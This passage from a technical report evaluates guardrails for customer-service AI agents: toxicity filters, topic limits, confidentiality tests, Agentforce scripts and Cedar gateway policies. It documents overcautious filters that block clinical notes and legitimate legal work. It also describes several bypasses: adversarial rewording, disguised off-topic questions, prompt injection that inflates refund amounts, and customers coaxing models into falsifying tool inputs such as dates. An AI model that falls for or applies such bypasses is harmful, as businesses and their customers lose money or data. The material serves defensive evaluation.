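Llama-3.1-8B flagged nearly everything, while OLMo-2-7B missed more than half of the harmful items. A company that turns a general-purpose model into a filter could get either result, so it should measure false alarms and misses separately. Most of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

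A model can also err in different directions on different tests. ShieldGemma rarely raised a false alarm in Hu's test. But *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models on the prompts and reasoning of AI systems and found that the ShieldGemma models blocked far too much safe content. The two tests use different texts and define unsafe content differently, so one published false-alarm rate is weak evidence of how the same model will behave on a retailer's messages.

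A newer version of a filter can be worse at the task a company cares about. Kang and colleagues compared four generations of Llama Guard on rules from Instagram. The average score roughly doubled from the first generation to the fourth, mostly because the newer models covered more kinds of harm, but the fourth did slightly worse than the third on hate speech. A company should therefore repeat its tests when a vendor changes the model behind a filter.

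Deliberate rewording also lowers detection. When Kang and colleagues altered harmful texts that five leading guard models had all caught, between 20% and 93% got through, depending on the model.

Sending doubtful cases to a person can reduce errors if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Hu ranked each model's decisions by confidence and set aside the least certain half, as if for human review. The error rate on the remaining half fell for every model, but by very different amounts. All six of the main general-purpose models were overconfident, meaning they were right less often than their confidence implied. A single numerical correction per model reduced this mismatch by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The correction made the scores more accurate as percentages, but it did not make the filters better at finding toxic text, because it left every decision and the order of the cases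 unchanged.

### Identity groups and dialects

Average error rates can hide large differences between groups of people. Hartmann and colleagues tested Google's service on 400 texts about Jewish people from the ToxiGen dataset, half of them hateful and half harmless. The service flagged 385, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts.

The researchers tested whether the identity words themselves raised the scores by replacing a word for a minority with one for the corresponding majority and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. Harmless sentences generally scored as more hateful when they named the minority. The effect was strongest for "gay", which raised scores by 0.24 on average. However, sentences with words for Latino people often scored slightly lower than the same sentences with "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

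A likely cause is that the training data contained many hateful sentences about these groups and few ordinary ones, so the models learned to treat the groups' names as a sign of toxicity. A customer could then set off the filter by complaining that a shop assistant refused to serve him because he is gay.

The same tendency makes filters miss hate that names no group. Two of the researchers examined a sample of the misses and classed 19% to 28% of them, depending on the service, as implied hate. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" also lowered the scores of hateful texts.

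Dialects accounted for between 1% and 7% of the false alarms in the sample. This range doesn't measure how often a filter blocks people who write in a dialect, because a dialect that is rare in the test data can account for few of the errors even if the filter often flags it wrongly.

In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 filters on 1,341 texts in Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, and on translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Singlish speakers say "jump down MRT track", a reference to the city's metro, to express frustration, but most of the filters treated the phrase as a serious sign of self-harm. A filter that takes figures of speech literally could make the same mistake with the customer whose kettle "nearly killed me".

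### Other languages

Chua and colleagues scored the filters by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 100 that is high only when both are.

| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| Perspective | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
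| gpt-oss-safeguard | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |

Bedrock's scores of 0.6 mean it caught fewer than one in 200 of the harmful texts in Chinese and Tamil. The researchers used default settings, so their result doesn't show how other configurations would perform. Still, a company that tested its filter only in English and then opened the agent to Tamil speakers could have almost no filter for them. Google's Model Armor averaged 69.5 across the four languages, and Azure AI Content Safety averaged 66.2.

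The high scores also warrant some caution. About 77% of the texts were unsafe, so a filter that flagged everything would have had an F1 score of about 87, higher than the average of any of the 13 filters. On such a dataset, F1 is much more sensitive to misses than to false alarms. The researchers also created some of the texts specifically to defeat five filters, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, which puts those five at a disadvantage against Google's.

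A filter may also be unreliable for a regional variety of a language it officially supports. *TWGuard* (2026), which studies content moderation in Taiwan, makes this point about Chinese and notes that researchers have mostly tested whole languages. Salesforce acknowledges a similar weakness with region-specific language. None of these audits tested Salesforce's filter, which doesn't support Chinese, Malay or Tamil.

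### Medical, legal and complaint records

Some professions routinely deal with violence, sex and self-harm. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes using GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure to summarise patients' hospital stays at Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust in London. The default filter classified language in some clinical notes as violent and blocked the prompts. The team had to set up its own filter configuration before the system would work properly. The paper doesn't report how many prompts the filter blocked.

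In an earlier American study, *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, researchers sent 200 emergency-department notes to GPT-4 through Azure, and the content filter prevented a usable answer for three (1.5%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.3% and 4%. The losses are unlikely to be random, because notes about assaults or suicide attempts are more likely to set off the filter. A hospital could therefore lose few summaries overall but many of those for its most vulnerable patients.

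The evidence on legal text comes from artificial examples that Kang and colleagues based on the rules of bar associations and similar bodies, pairing each unsafe text with a harmless one on the same subject. Llama Guard 2 caught 87% of the violations with an F1 of 62, which implies that roughly half of its flags were wrong. Flagging texts at random would do about as well on an evenly split dataset. A law firm using such a filter would have much of its legitimate work blocked.

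Azure AI Content Safety, by contrast, caught only 0.3% of the legal violations and none of the financial ones. These violations included forged documents, money laundering and insider trading, which Azure's four categories don't cover. Bedrock caught 33% of the legal violations and 53% of the financial ones. IBM's smaller Granite Guardian model had the highest F1 scores in both fields, 80 for law and 90 for finance, and caught 74% of the legal violations and 86% of the financial ones. Kang's team includes researchers from Virtue AI, an AI security company with a commercial interest in the subject, but the team's data and code are public.

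None of these studies measured errors on customer complaints. A complaints department has good reason to expect false alarms, because its customers swear, describe injuries and quote the insults they are complaining about. A company that wants its agent to handle complaints would have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own records.

### Which vendors publish error rates

Hartmann and colleagues found that, of the five services they audited, only Perspective had documentation with useful performance figures and detailed advice on thresholds. Jigsaw reported an AUC of 97% to 99% for Perspective on its own test data. The auditors found similar values on Civil Comments but only 70% to 83% on the other three datasets, so even an accurate vendor figure can be a poor guide to performance on other text.

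Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google left customers to set thresholds largely on their own. In its documentation, Google told customers not to rely on the scores for accuracy and disclaimed responsibility for their use in business decisions. The review dates from the time of the audit, and these companies may have published more since. OpenAI, for example, has released a technical report with performance evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard, its model that takes a written policy as input.

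Salesforce gives no recall or false-alarm rate in its developer guide. Its researchers reported that a newer model outperformed the older classifiers, but the company hasn't said which model its customers' filter uses.

Developers of open guard models more often publish test scores, but these models can also score lower on other tests. WildGuard's developers reported an average F1 of 86 on standard English benchmarks, while Chua and colleagues measured an average of 47 across the four languages they tested.

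### How test data differs from a company's conversations

Public tests contain far more harmful text than a company's agent is likely to handle. Hartmann and colleagues, Hu, and Kang and colleagues all used about half harmful and half harmless examples, so that a filter couldn't score well by always giving the same answer. This is a sensible way to compare filters, but a filter's precision on such a test will be much higher than its precision at a company where one reply in 1,000 is toxic.

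The harmless examples are unusual too. Hu's benchmarks include harmless questions that sound dangerous, and Kang and colleagues rewrote harmful texts into harmless ones on the same subject. Such examples probably trigger false alarms more often than the shop's routine questions about refunds would.

Most of the texts are also single comments or requests, whereas an agent's reply may be harmful only because of what the customer said earlier. In Kang and colleagues' tests on programming and cybersecurity, most guard models did better when they were given a conversation rather than an isolated message. A filter that checks each message separately can't use the earlier messages.

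The labels used to measure errors are open to dispute, so part of any published error rate reflects disagreement over what counts as harmful. When Hartmann and colleagues examined a sample of the errors, they judged that 2% to 13% of the supposed false alarms, depending on the service, were hateful, and that 7% to 12% of the supposed misses were not.

A company can estimate its filter's false-alarm rate by having employees read a random sample of its agent's replies. If the rate is 1%, a sample of 2,000 should contain about 20 false alarms. The same sample would contain only about two toxic replies, too few to estimate recall. The company could test the filter on employee-written toxic examples, but the result would depend on how closely these resemble the agent's real toxic replies.

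## Restrictions written as instructions to the model

A builder can tell the shop's agent in ordinary language to handle only orders and returns. In Agentforce, the model may misread the descriptions used to route a message to a subagent, or the subagent's instructions. The subagent's list of actions is a firmer limit, because the model can't run an action that the platform doesn't offer it.

### Routing a message to a subagent

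Salesforce calls the component that picks a subagent the Agent Router. Its prompt doesn't include the subagents' instructions, so editing those instructions has no effect on routing, as Kharrat and van Leuken point out. If the shop's builder writes "Never handle warranty claims" in the returns subagent's instructions, the router can still send warranty claims there, so the exclusion belongs in that subagent's description.

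In an example from Kharrat and van Leuken, a customer asks about the warranty on a watch, but none of the descriptions of the agent's four subagents mentions warranties. The model picks order management as the closest match and looks up the order. This helps the customer, but the hidden off-topic subagent takes over only when nothing else fits, so a request that only resembles the shop's business can reach a subagent with real actions. They recommend no more than about ten subagents, with about ten actions each, and descriptions that differ clearly in meaning.

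Because the router chooses a subagent again at every message, a rule can also stop applying partway through a conversation. Suppose only the returns subagent has the instruction "Never reveal another customer's address". If the customer then asks about a delivery and the router switches to the order management subagent, the prompt no longer includes that instruction. Salesforce's guide describes global instructions as a planned feature. Without them, the builder has to repeat the rule in every subagent that needs it.

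### "Always" and "never" instructions

The shop's returns subagent might contain these instructions:

- Always look up the order before you discuss a refund.
- Never refund $500 or more without an employee's approval.
- Never mention competitors.

The order of an agent's actions is hard to guarantee with written instructions. Agentforce sends all the instructions together in no particular order, so if a builder puts "Check the interviewers' availability" in one box and "Then propose a time" in the next, it is unclear what "then" refers to. Kharrat and van Leuken advise putting the whole sequence in one instruction, but they warn that a model told to "always" run a certain action first may still run the actions in a different order.

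The ban on mentioning competitors is too broad because it could make the agent refuse to say whether a product works with a competitor's. Kharrat and van Leuken would instead tell the agent to discuss competitors with "the company's best interest in mind". That wording should cause fewer needless refusals, but the model has to work out what the company's interest is. A compliance officer would also struggle to test whether a reply obeyed the instruction.

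For the most important rules, such as the refund limit, they suggest emphatic words like "mandatory" and "strictly enforced". They also recommend using five to ten instructions, because longer lists can confuse the model. Emphasis may make the model more likely to comply, but it doesn't prevent a $740 refund that exceeds the limit, because the refund action is still available to the model.

The list determines which tools the model can use, but not how it uses them. If the returns subagent has no action for changing a delivery address, no customer can get the model to change one, although its reply might still include a false confirmation. But the refund tool that the shop needs for $40 kettles can also refund $740 for a coffee machine.

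### Topic limits as classification

A topic limit requires the model to decide whether each request falls within the agent's job. Like a toxicity filter, it can cause false alarms and misses, but the right label depends on the agent. A request to book a hotel is fine for a travel company's agent but out of scope for a bank's, even though nothing in the wording is offensive or suspicious.

Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe how Uber enforces such limits with a separate model that checks each customer message and each final reply. They considered four ways of making the decision:

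- **Similarity search** turns the message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with stored examples of allowed and forbidden requests.
- **A language model** reads the message along with a written description of what the agent may do.
- **A hybrid** settles clear cases by similarity and sends the rest to a language model.
- **A trained classifier** learns from examples for particular agents.

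Uber chose the language model. The team rated it and the hybrid highest for accuracy, but the hybrid required maintaining two systems. Similarity search was the fastest but did poorly on new kinds of requests, and the trained classifier did worse on agents it hadn't seen in training. The paper rates the methods from low to high and reports no error rates, so the ratings explain Uber's choice but don't show how much the methods differ.

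Results also depended on the model. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate messages. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Uber adopted, approved 99% to 100% but let through 15% of a general set of attacks.

Pal and colleagues measured how much the written description matters. They gave the same model five different descriptions and tested each on 2,000 messages and replies for four imaginary agents, which handled office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. About half of the items were legitimate.

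| What the model received | Out-of-scope items caught | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 57.3% | 92.6% | 3.7% |
| A list of allowed requests | 83.3% | 96.8% | 3.7% |
| The same list after one revision | 93.5% | 97.0% | 3.6% |
| A list of forbidden requests | 14.5% | 87.2% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 96.8% | 99.2% | 8.2% |

The list of forbidden requests caught most attacks but hardly any harmless requests outside the agent's job. Even a builder who can describe the known attacks can't list everything a bank's agent shouldn't do. This is a good reason to state what an agent may do, as in "Only help with orders and returns", rather than write a long list of "never" instructions.

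In Pal and colleagues' tests, adding a list of forbidden requests to a list of allowed ones cut the misses from 47 to 20 but raised the false alarms from 36 to 82. They conclude that the forbidden list adds nothing useful, but a bank might accept the extra false alarms to get fewer misses, while a shop probably wouldn't.

The test also favours the allowed list, because the researchers labelled the messages according to the same list they gave the model. They revised the list after studying its errors on the test, which could have inflated the result, but a revised list did about as well on messages they had held back. Most of the data is synthetic and probably tidier than what real customers write. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote nearly half of the benchmark, and software generated most of the attacks from templates.

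At a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, a shop with 10,000 legitimate messages a day would turn away 360 of them. Uber reports that in production its guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% and wrongly allows less than 2%, but outsiders can't check those figures.

The guardrail also blocked 92% of test messages that combined an allowed request with a forbidden one. A customer who asks about a late parcel and also requests a poem might therefore get no answer about the parcel.

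Persona Guardrail doesn't check tool calls. The polite request to refund a $740 coffee machine is within the shop agent's job, so even a topic limit that worked perfectly would allow it.

### How well models keep to their scope

Public tests provide little evidence on whether agents obey a company's particular rules. Most agent benchmarks don't state security or safety requirements that a tester could verify, according to the Carnegie Mellon study *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026). There is better evidence on whether models stay on an assigned topic.

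In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) created 21 agents, including a bank helper, an HR helper and a medical scheduler, by giving language models detailed written instructions. The instructions covered the agent's role, what it could and couldn't do, how to resist prompt injection and what to say when it refused. The researchers then asked each agent questions within its job and 3,351 factual exam questions outside it.

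They also used a language model to disguise the exam questions as part of the agent's work without changing their substance. In the shop, the equivalent would be a physics problem rewritten as a question about how fast a kettle cools. The table gives English results for some of the models.

| Model | Proper requests accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
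| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The paper's subtitle says that models enter the wrong chat "almost always". That description fits Llama-3.3 70B on disguised questions, but not Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company's choice of model can matter more than the wording of its instructions. A high refusal rate isn't enough, because GPT-4o mini had one but also refused about a third of proper requests. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

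To combine the results, Lei and colleagues average the two refusal rates, R, and then take the harmonic mean of R and the acceptance rate, A:

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

GPT-5's refusal rates average 80.9%, and its acceptance rate is 99.1%, for a combined score of 89%. Like F1, this score is high only when both numbers are high. The score obscures GPT-5's weaker performance on disguised questions, more than a third of which it answered.

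After the researchers let one disguised question succeed, the HR helper was less likely to refuse the next question. With Llama-3.3 70B, the refusal rate fell from 69% to 3% for disguised questions and from nearly 100% to 53% for plain ones. With Mistral 24B, it fell from 93% to 29% for disguised questions, but the model still refused 99% of plain ones. An agent's first few refusals are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave later in the same conversation.

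A short reminder after the customer's message, telling the model to forget the text above and focus on its original instructions, sometimes helped a great deal. With the reminder, Llama-3.3 70B refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of proper requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 94% of disguised questions, up from 37%, but its acceptance of proper requests fell from 97% to 57%. A builder who adds such a reminder has to retest both disguised questions and proper requests.

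Lei and colleagues treat an answer to a harmless exam question as a sign that the agent no longer keeps to its limits. That may go too far, since a model might solve a harmless physics problem and still refuse to pay an unapproved refund. The benchmark measures whether models stay on topic, so its results are not direct evidence about forbidden tool calls.

### How well models keep information confidential

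Confidentiality is closer to the rules that companies care about. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in simulated companies with realistic customer and sales records. The team, from Salesforce's AI research group, gave the models tools for searching the records and prepared 240 requests per company that an agent ought to refuse. These were split evenly among requests for other customers' private details, internal business data, and confidential company knowledge such as unpublished pricing strategies. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was a refusal or otherwise recognised that the information was confidential.

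With the standard instructions, no model refused more than 3% of the requests. The researchers then added explicit guidelines to decline requests for sensitive information. The table shows the effect on six of the nine models at a company that sells to other businesses. "Tasks completed" refers to two ordinary customer-facing tasks, scored with and without the guidelines.

| Model | Refused without guidelines | Refused with guidelines | Refused with guidelines, longer conversation | Tasks completed |
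|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 62.9% | 47.9% | 8.5% → 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1% | 37.5% | 28.8% | 18.1% → 17.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 34.2% | 26.7% | 12.2% → 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 21.3% | 38.8% → 33.1% |
| o1 | 0.4% | 24.2% | 17.9% | 13.2% → 12.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 20.6% → 22.5% |

The near-zero results without guidelines are weaker evidence than they look, because the benchmark rewards opposite answers to nearly identical requests. In one part, an agent earns points for analysing the company's sales cycles. In the confidentiality part, it is supposed to refuse similar questions, because a customer shouldn't see the analysis. The system prompt was the same in both parts, and an agent that doesn't know whether it is talking to an employee or a customer can't get both right unless the request itself indicates which answer is correct.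 This objection is weaker for requests about another customer's phone number.

The results with guidelines are more informative because the models had a written rule to follow. Only GPT-4o mini refused more than half of the requests. Replies that weren't refusals didn't necessarily reveal secrets, since these models often failed at ordinary tasks and some may have tried to answer but found nothing.

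Huang and colleagues describe a trade-off between confidentiality and usefulness, though its size varied a lot. With the guidelines, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed fewer tasks, GPT-4o mini completed the same number, and Llama 4 Maverick completed slightly more. The largest drop was in longer conversations, where Gemini 2.0 Flash's completion rate fell from 26.1% to 15.1%.

On its website, Salesforce presents these results as a weakness of "generic LLM agents". The researchers didn't test Agentforce, so their results don't show that it does any better. They ran the models with ReAct, which Agentforce also builds on.

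A newer experiment shows that a few words in the data can also make a model share data more freely. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (2026) measured how often models copied data fields word for word to another agent. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 37 of 40 runs when the fields were labelled public, 5 of 40 when they had no label, and 1 of 40 when they were labelled confidential. The study draws no conclusion about the confidential label because the model rarely shared unlabelled fields anyway. The effect of the public label is a concern if an outsider can write to the records an agent reads.

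### Why Salesforce added Agent Script

Besides behaving unpredictably, agents in the earlier Agentforce could lose information a customer had already given and return to steps the customer had finished, according to Salesforce. Even a simple exchange needed at least three calls to a language model, to choose a subagent, choose an action and write the reply. Salesforce doesn't say how often customers ran into these problems. Amla's anecdote about an agent that began approving forbidden refunds may be a customer's experience of this kind, but it's unclear from the anecdote whether the agent had written instructions not to approve them.

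Kharrat and van Leuken place Agent Script at the top of six levels of control. The right-hand column applies each level to the shop.

| Level | What the builder adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subagents and actions with descriptions | The model can look up orders and issue refunds as it sees fit |
| 2 | Written instructions | "Never refund $500 or more without approval" |
| 3 | Company data | The model reads the current returns policy |
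| 4 | Variables, which store facts during the conversation | The platform hides the refund action until an approval exists |
| 5 | Actions with fixed steps | One action checks the order, the limit and the approval before it pays |
| 6 | Agent Script | Code decides which steps must run, and when |

Salesforce groups the first five levels as "guided autonomy" because the model still chooses what to do next. The change at level 4 matters more to a company that wants to prevent forbidden refunds, because a condition on a stored variable can then hide an action completely. At level 5, the action itself can block a $740 refund whenever the model calls it. Level 6 adds control over the order of steps, such as requiring an identity check before the model generates any text.

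Kharrat and van Leuken suggest starting with the lower levels, reading the logs, and scripting the parts where the agent is inconsistent. They don't recommend scripting everything, since a personal shopper has no single correct sequence of questions and a script for 500 different IT problems would be very hard to maintain. Their approach is sensible for tone or product advice, but for the refund limit it would mean waiting for the agent to break the rule before scripting it.

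### One refund rule, written twice

As an instruction, the shop's rule takes one line:

> Never refund $500 or more without an employee's approval.

The model has to work out the amount, determine whether an approval exists, and remember the rule while a friendly customer explains about her sister's present. In simplified Agent Script, the same rule could look like this:

```
run @actions.check_refund with order=@variables.order_number
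set @variables.amount = @outputs.amount
set @variables.refund_allowed = @outputs.allowed

if @variables.refund_allowed == true:
    | Offer the refund, and issue it if the customer accepts.
else:
    | Explain that an employee has to approve this refund first.

issue_refund with amount=@variables.amount
    available when @variables.refund_allowed == true
```

The lines that begin with a vertical bar are instructions for the model, and the platform runs the rest as code. The action check_refund is an ordinary program, written by the shop, that looks up the order and returns "true" if nobody has refunded it yet and either the amount is under $500 or an approval is on record. For the coffee machine it returns "false", so the platform removes issue_refund from the model's list. The model still writes the explanation, and may write it badly, but it has no refund action to call.

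The code is safe only if the model can't change the data that the code checks. Salesforce warns builders never to let the model set the variable that controls an action. If the model could record an approval because the customer said a manager had agreed, the rule would again depend on the model's judgement. The refund amount also has to come from the stored variable. Otherwise the model could pass the check for a $40 order and then enter $740 in the refund tool.

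The model could also repeat an action. Agentforce reruns a subagent's script after each action and each new message, and it doesn't hide an action just because the model has already used it. Without the check for an earlier refund, the model could refund the customer twice.

Builders who don't write code can describe the steps in ordinary language, and Agentforce turns the description into a script. The script is safer than an instruction that the model reinterprets in every conversation, because the builder can read and test the script before launch. The translation could still be wrong, for instance by allowing exactly $500 when the builder meant to exclude it.

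Some of Salesforce's promises about scripts are too strong. Kharrat and van Leuken say that code in the after_reasoning block, which runs after the model's work, always runs, but Salesforce's guide for architects says the platform skips this block when an action's output goes straight to the customer. A shop that used the block to record refunds could therefore miss some of them. The guide recommends moving essential steps to the start of the next subagent.

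A script that locks an agent into one subagent can stop it from moving to another and using its actions, but the model still writes the replies and could discuss unapproved subagents. Kharrat and van Leuken also call such discussion "mathematically impossible" under a script. Yet in their example of an aircraft inspection, the model has a written instruction to steer the technician back to the missing reading, which it could fail to follow like any other instruction.

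A script also applies only to the agent that contains it. If the shop builds a second agent for its phone line and connects it to the same refund system, the $500 limit won't apply there unless someone writes it again for that agent or puts it in a gateway that both agents' tool calls must pass through.

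## Permissions checked outside the model before a tool call runs

To enforce the shop's $500 limit on Amazon's AgentCore, an administrator attaches a policy engine to a gateway. The engine stores the company's rules and checks each tool call against them before the tool runs.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* treats the model as untrusted and therefore puts the control between the model and its tools. It explains that AWS doesn't rely mainly on fixed workflows, which give up most of the benefit of using a model, or on human approval of every step, which employees get tired of giving.

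### How the gateway describes a refund

Suppose the agent wants to refund the $40 kettle. The gateway receives the tool call along with an access token, a signed record from a login system that identifies the caller. AWS's *Policy Overview* shows how the gateway turns the two into a request in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. The request has four parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the kettle refund |
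|---|---|---|
| Principal | Who is asking | The account in the token |
| Action | What the caller wants to do | Run the refund tool |
| Resource | Where the caller wants to do it | The shop's gateway |
| Context | Facts about this call | Order 12345, amount 40 |

A Cedar rule specifies which principals, actions and resources it covers. It can also set conditions on the tool's inputs, such as a maximum amount, or on details in the token, such as the caller's role. The inputs are less trustworthy than the token because the model writes them, and a customer can influence what it writes. The model can't change the token, so a customer who convinces the agent that she is a manager still doesn't get a manager's permissions.

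In AWS's example, the token the gateway receives belongs to an account called "refund-agent". If the shop's agent uses one such account for everybody, the rules can't distinguish one customer from another. For the rules to do so, the shop would have to pass on a token for the logged-in customer.

### Three calls checked by hand

The shop's limit looks like this in Cedar, with the gateway's address shortened:

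```
permit(
  // who is asking
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  // which tool
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___issue_refund",
  // through which gateway
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:...:gateway/shop"
)
when {
  // only this account
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&
  // only below the limit
  context.input.amount < 500
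};
```

The rule lets the account "refund-agent" issue refunds of less than $500 through the shop's gateway. Cedar first checks whether the principal, action and resource match, and evaluates the condition only if they do. Suppose this is the shop's only rule and "refund-agent" makes three calls:

| Call | Does the tool match? | Is the condition true? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 for the kettle | Yes | Yes, 40 is less than 500 | Allow |
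| Refund $740 for the coffee machine | Yes | No, 740 is not less than 500 | Deny |
| Change the delivery address on an order | No | Cedar doesn't evaluate it | Deny |

Cedar denies the address change because no rule permits it, even though no rule forbids it. This convention is called default deny. Cedar also denies the $740 refund because the only permit rule doesn't apply to that amount. A policy engine with no rules therefore denies everything, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*.

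When no rule applies, Cedar returns an empty list of deciding rules. That list looks the same whether the agent exceeded a limit or the administrator forgot to write a rule, so an employee investigating a refusal has to look at the call itself.

The comparison with 500 works if the refund tool declares its amounts as integers. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the gateway converts other numbers to a separate Decimal type, which needs a different form of comparison. If a developer changes the tool to accept cents, someone has to update the rule too.

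### Why a forbid rule overrides a permit rule

Cedar also has forbid rules. Its decision reduces to one line:

allow = (at least one permit rule applies) and (no forbid rule applies)

Suppose the shop adds a rule that forbids refunds more than 90 days after an order. If a customer then asks for a refund on a $40 kettle she ordered 120 days ago, both the permit rule and the forbid rule apply, and Cedar denies the refund regardless of which rule is listed first.

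According to Cedar's documentation, this design lets an administrator understand a forbid rule without reading the permit rules, because no permit rule, present or future, can override it. This is useful in an emergency, when an administrator can stop every tool call through the gateway by adding a forbid rule with no conditions, like the one in AWS's *Common policy patterns*. Narrower versions can disable one faulty tool or suspend one user.

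A badly written forbid rule can block far more than its author intended. In one AWS example, a permit rule allows refunds under $100 for gold customers, but a forbid rule blocks refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers, so gold customers get no refunds. AWS's analysis software can detect this kind of conflict.

If Cedar can't evaluate a rule, for instance because the call lacks a field the rule uses, it skips that rule. Skipping a permit rule can only make the result stricter, but skipping a forbid rule can let through a call the rule was meant to block. Cedar's designers considered denying every request that caused an error, but decided against it because adding one faulty rule could then disable an application that worked well with 100 others. AWS reduces the risk by checking rules against the tools' declared inputs beforehand, and a rule can test whether an optional field exists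 before using it.

### Permitted and forbidden lists

With default deny, an administrator lists what the agent may do. The alternative is to permit everything except listed actions. Suppose a developer later connects a gift-card tool to a shop's gateway. Under default deny, the agent can't use the tool until somebody writes a rule permitting it. If the shop instead permits everything except refunds of $500 or more, the agent can use the tool immediately, and a customer might persuade it to issue a $740 gift card instead of a refund.

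The permitted list will sometimes block legitimate work, but customers or employees will probably notice and complain. A missing entry on a forbidden list may go unnoticed until somebody loses money. Pal and colleagues found a similar weakness in forbidden lists when they tested topic limits. It makes sense to use permit rules for ordinary work and forbid rules for the few limits that nobody should be able to override by accident.

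Permit rules can apply to a whole tool or to the values passed to it. Conijn (2026), in *Why Cedar Policies Matter for Your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, describes an agent with three tools for approving expenses: up to $50, from $50 to $200, and above $200. A company could give an agent only the small-expense tool, and an auditor could check this by reading a list of tools. But the $50 limit exists only in the tool's description, so a prompt injection could make the model call the tool with an amount of $2,000. Conijn therefore adds rules about the amount.

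Rules about input values are more precise, but they depend on what the inputs mean. If the refund tool has a separate currency field, a rule that checks only the amount treats 499 dollars and 499 pounds alike.

Conijn, who works for the consultancy Xebia, lists several advantages of putting such limits in a gateway rather than in each tool's code. The gateway stops a forbidden call before the tool uses any computing power, auditors can find all the rules in one place, and a programmer who rewrites a tool can't weaken them by mistake. He also recommends checking in the tool itself. That second check covers calls that bypass the gateway.

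### Data policies in Copilot Studio and user permissions in Agentforce

According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio's data policies also cover the triggers that start an agent without a person asking. A company can therefore prohibit a capability before any maker builds an agent that uses it. But Microsoft's overview describes control over capabilities and does not indicate that a data policy can compare a refund amount with $500.

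Agentforce agents work with the permissions of a Salesforce user. A customer-facing agent normally has its own user account, while an agent for employees uses the permissions of the employee it is helping. These permissions determine which kinds of records, fields, and individual records the user can read or change.

| | What it can express well | What it can't express, or not easily |
|---|---|---|
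| Cedar rules on AgentCore | "This account may refund less than $500" | Who owns an order, unless another program supplies that fact |
| Copilot Studio data policies | "Agents may not use this capability" | "Only for amounts under $500" |
| Agentforce user permissions | "This user may read these customers' records" | A different answer for a $40 and a $740 refund through the same action |

User permissions are enforced close to the data, so they work well for keeping one employee out of another's records. They are less useful for a shop's customer-facing agent, because its account usually needs access to every customer's orders. The shop then has to make the refund action itself check that the order belongs to the customer who is asking and that the amount is within the limit.

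When a Copilot Studio agent runs a tool with an employee's credentials, it can do only what that employee can do. But if the employee can issue refunds of any amount, an instruction planted in an email could make the agent issue one.

### What the guarantee covers

AWS advertises deterministic enforcement with "strong guarantees". This is an advantage over a written instruction, but it applies only to calls that pass through the gateway. If a developer connects the phone agent directly to the refund system, the shop's Cedar rule doesn't apply to those calls.

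The rules also don't cover all traffic through the gateway. AgentCore uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* states that the rules apply only to MCP tools, and that the gateway always allows MCP prompts (ready-made texts) and resources (readable data). If the shop offered its customer records as a resource, its Cedar rules wouldn't protect them.

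An administrator can also leave enforcement off by mistake. AgentCore has a log-only mode, which records whether a rule would have allowed or blocked a call but doesn't block anything. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* recommends it for trying out a new rule on real traffic, and AgentCore counts how many decisions the rule would have changed. However, each rule has its own switch, and the whole policy engine has another. A rule marked "active" still blocks nothing if the engine is in log-only mode.

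The check is also only as reliable as the information it receives. Cedar on AgentCore receives the caller's details, the tool's inputs and the current time, but it doesn't look up an order to find out who placed it. In AWS's own example of a 90-day refund limit, the order date is one of the tool's inputs, so the model supplies it. A customer who persuades the model to enter last week's date for an older order gets around the limit, even though Cedar evaluates the rule correctly.

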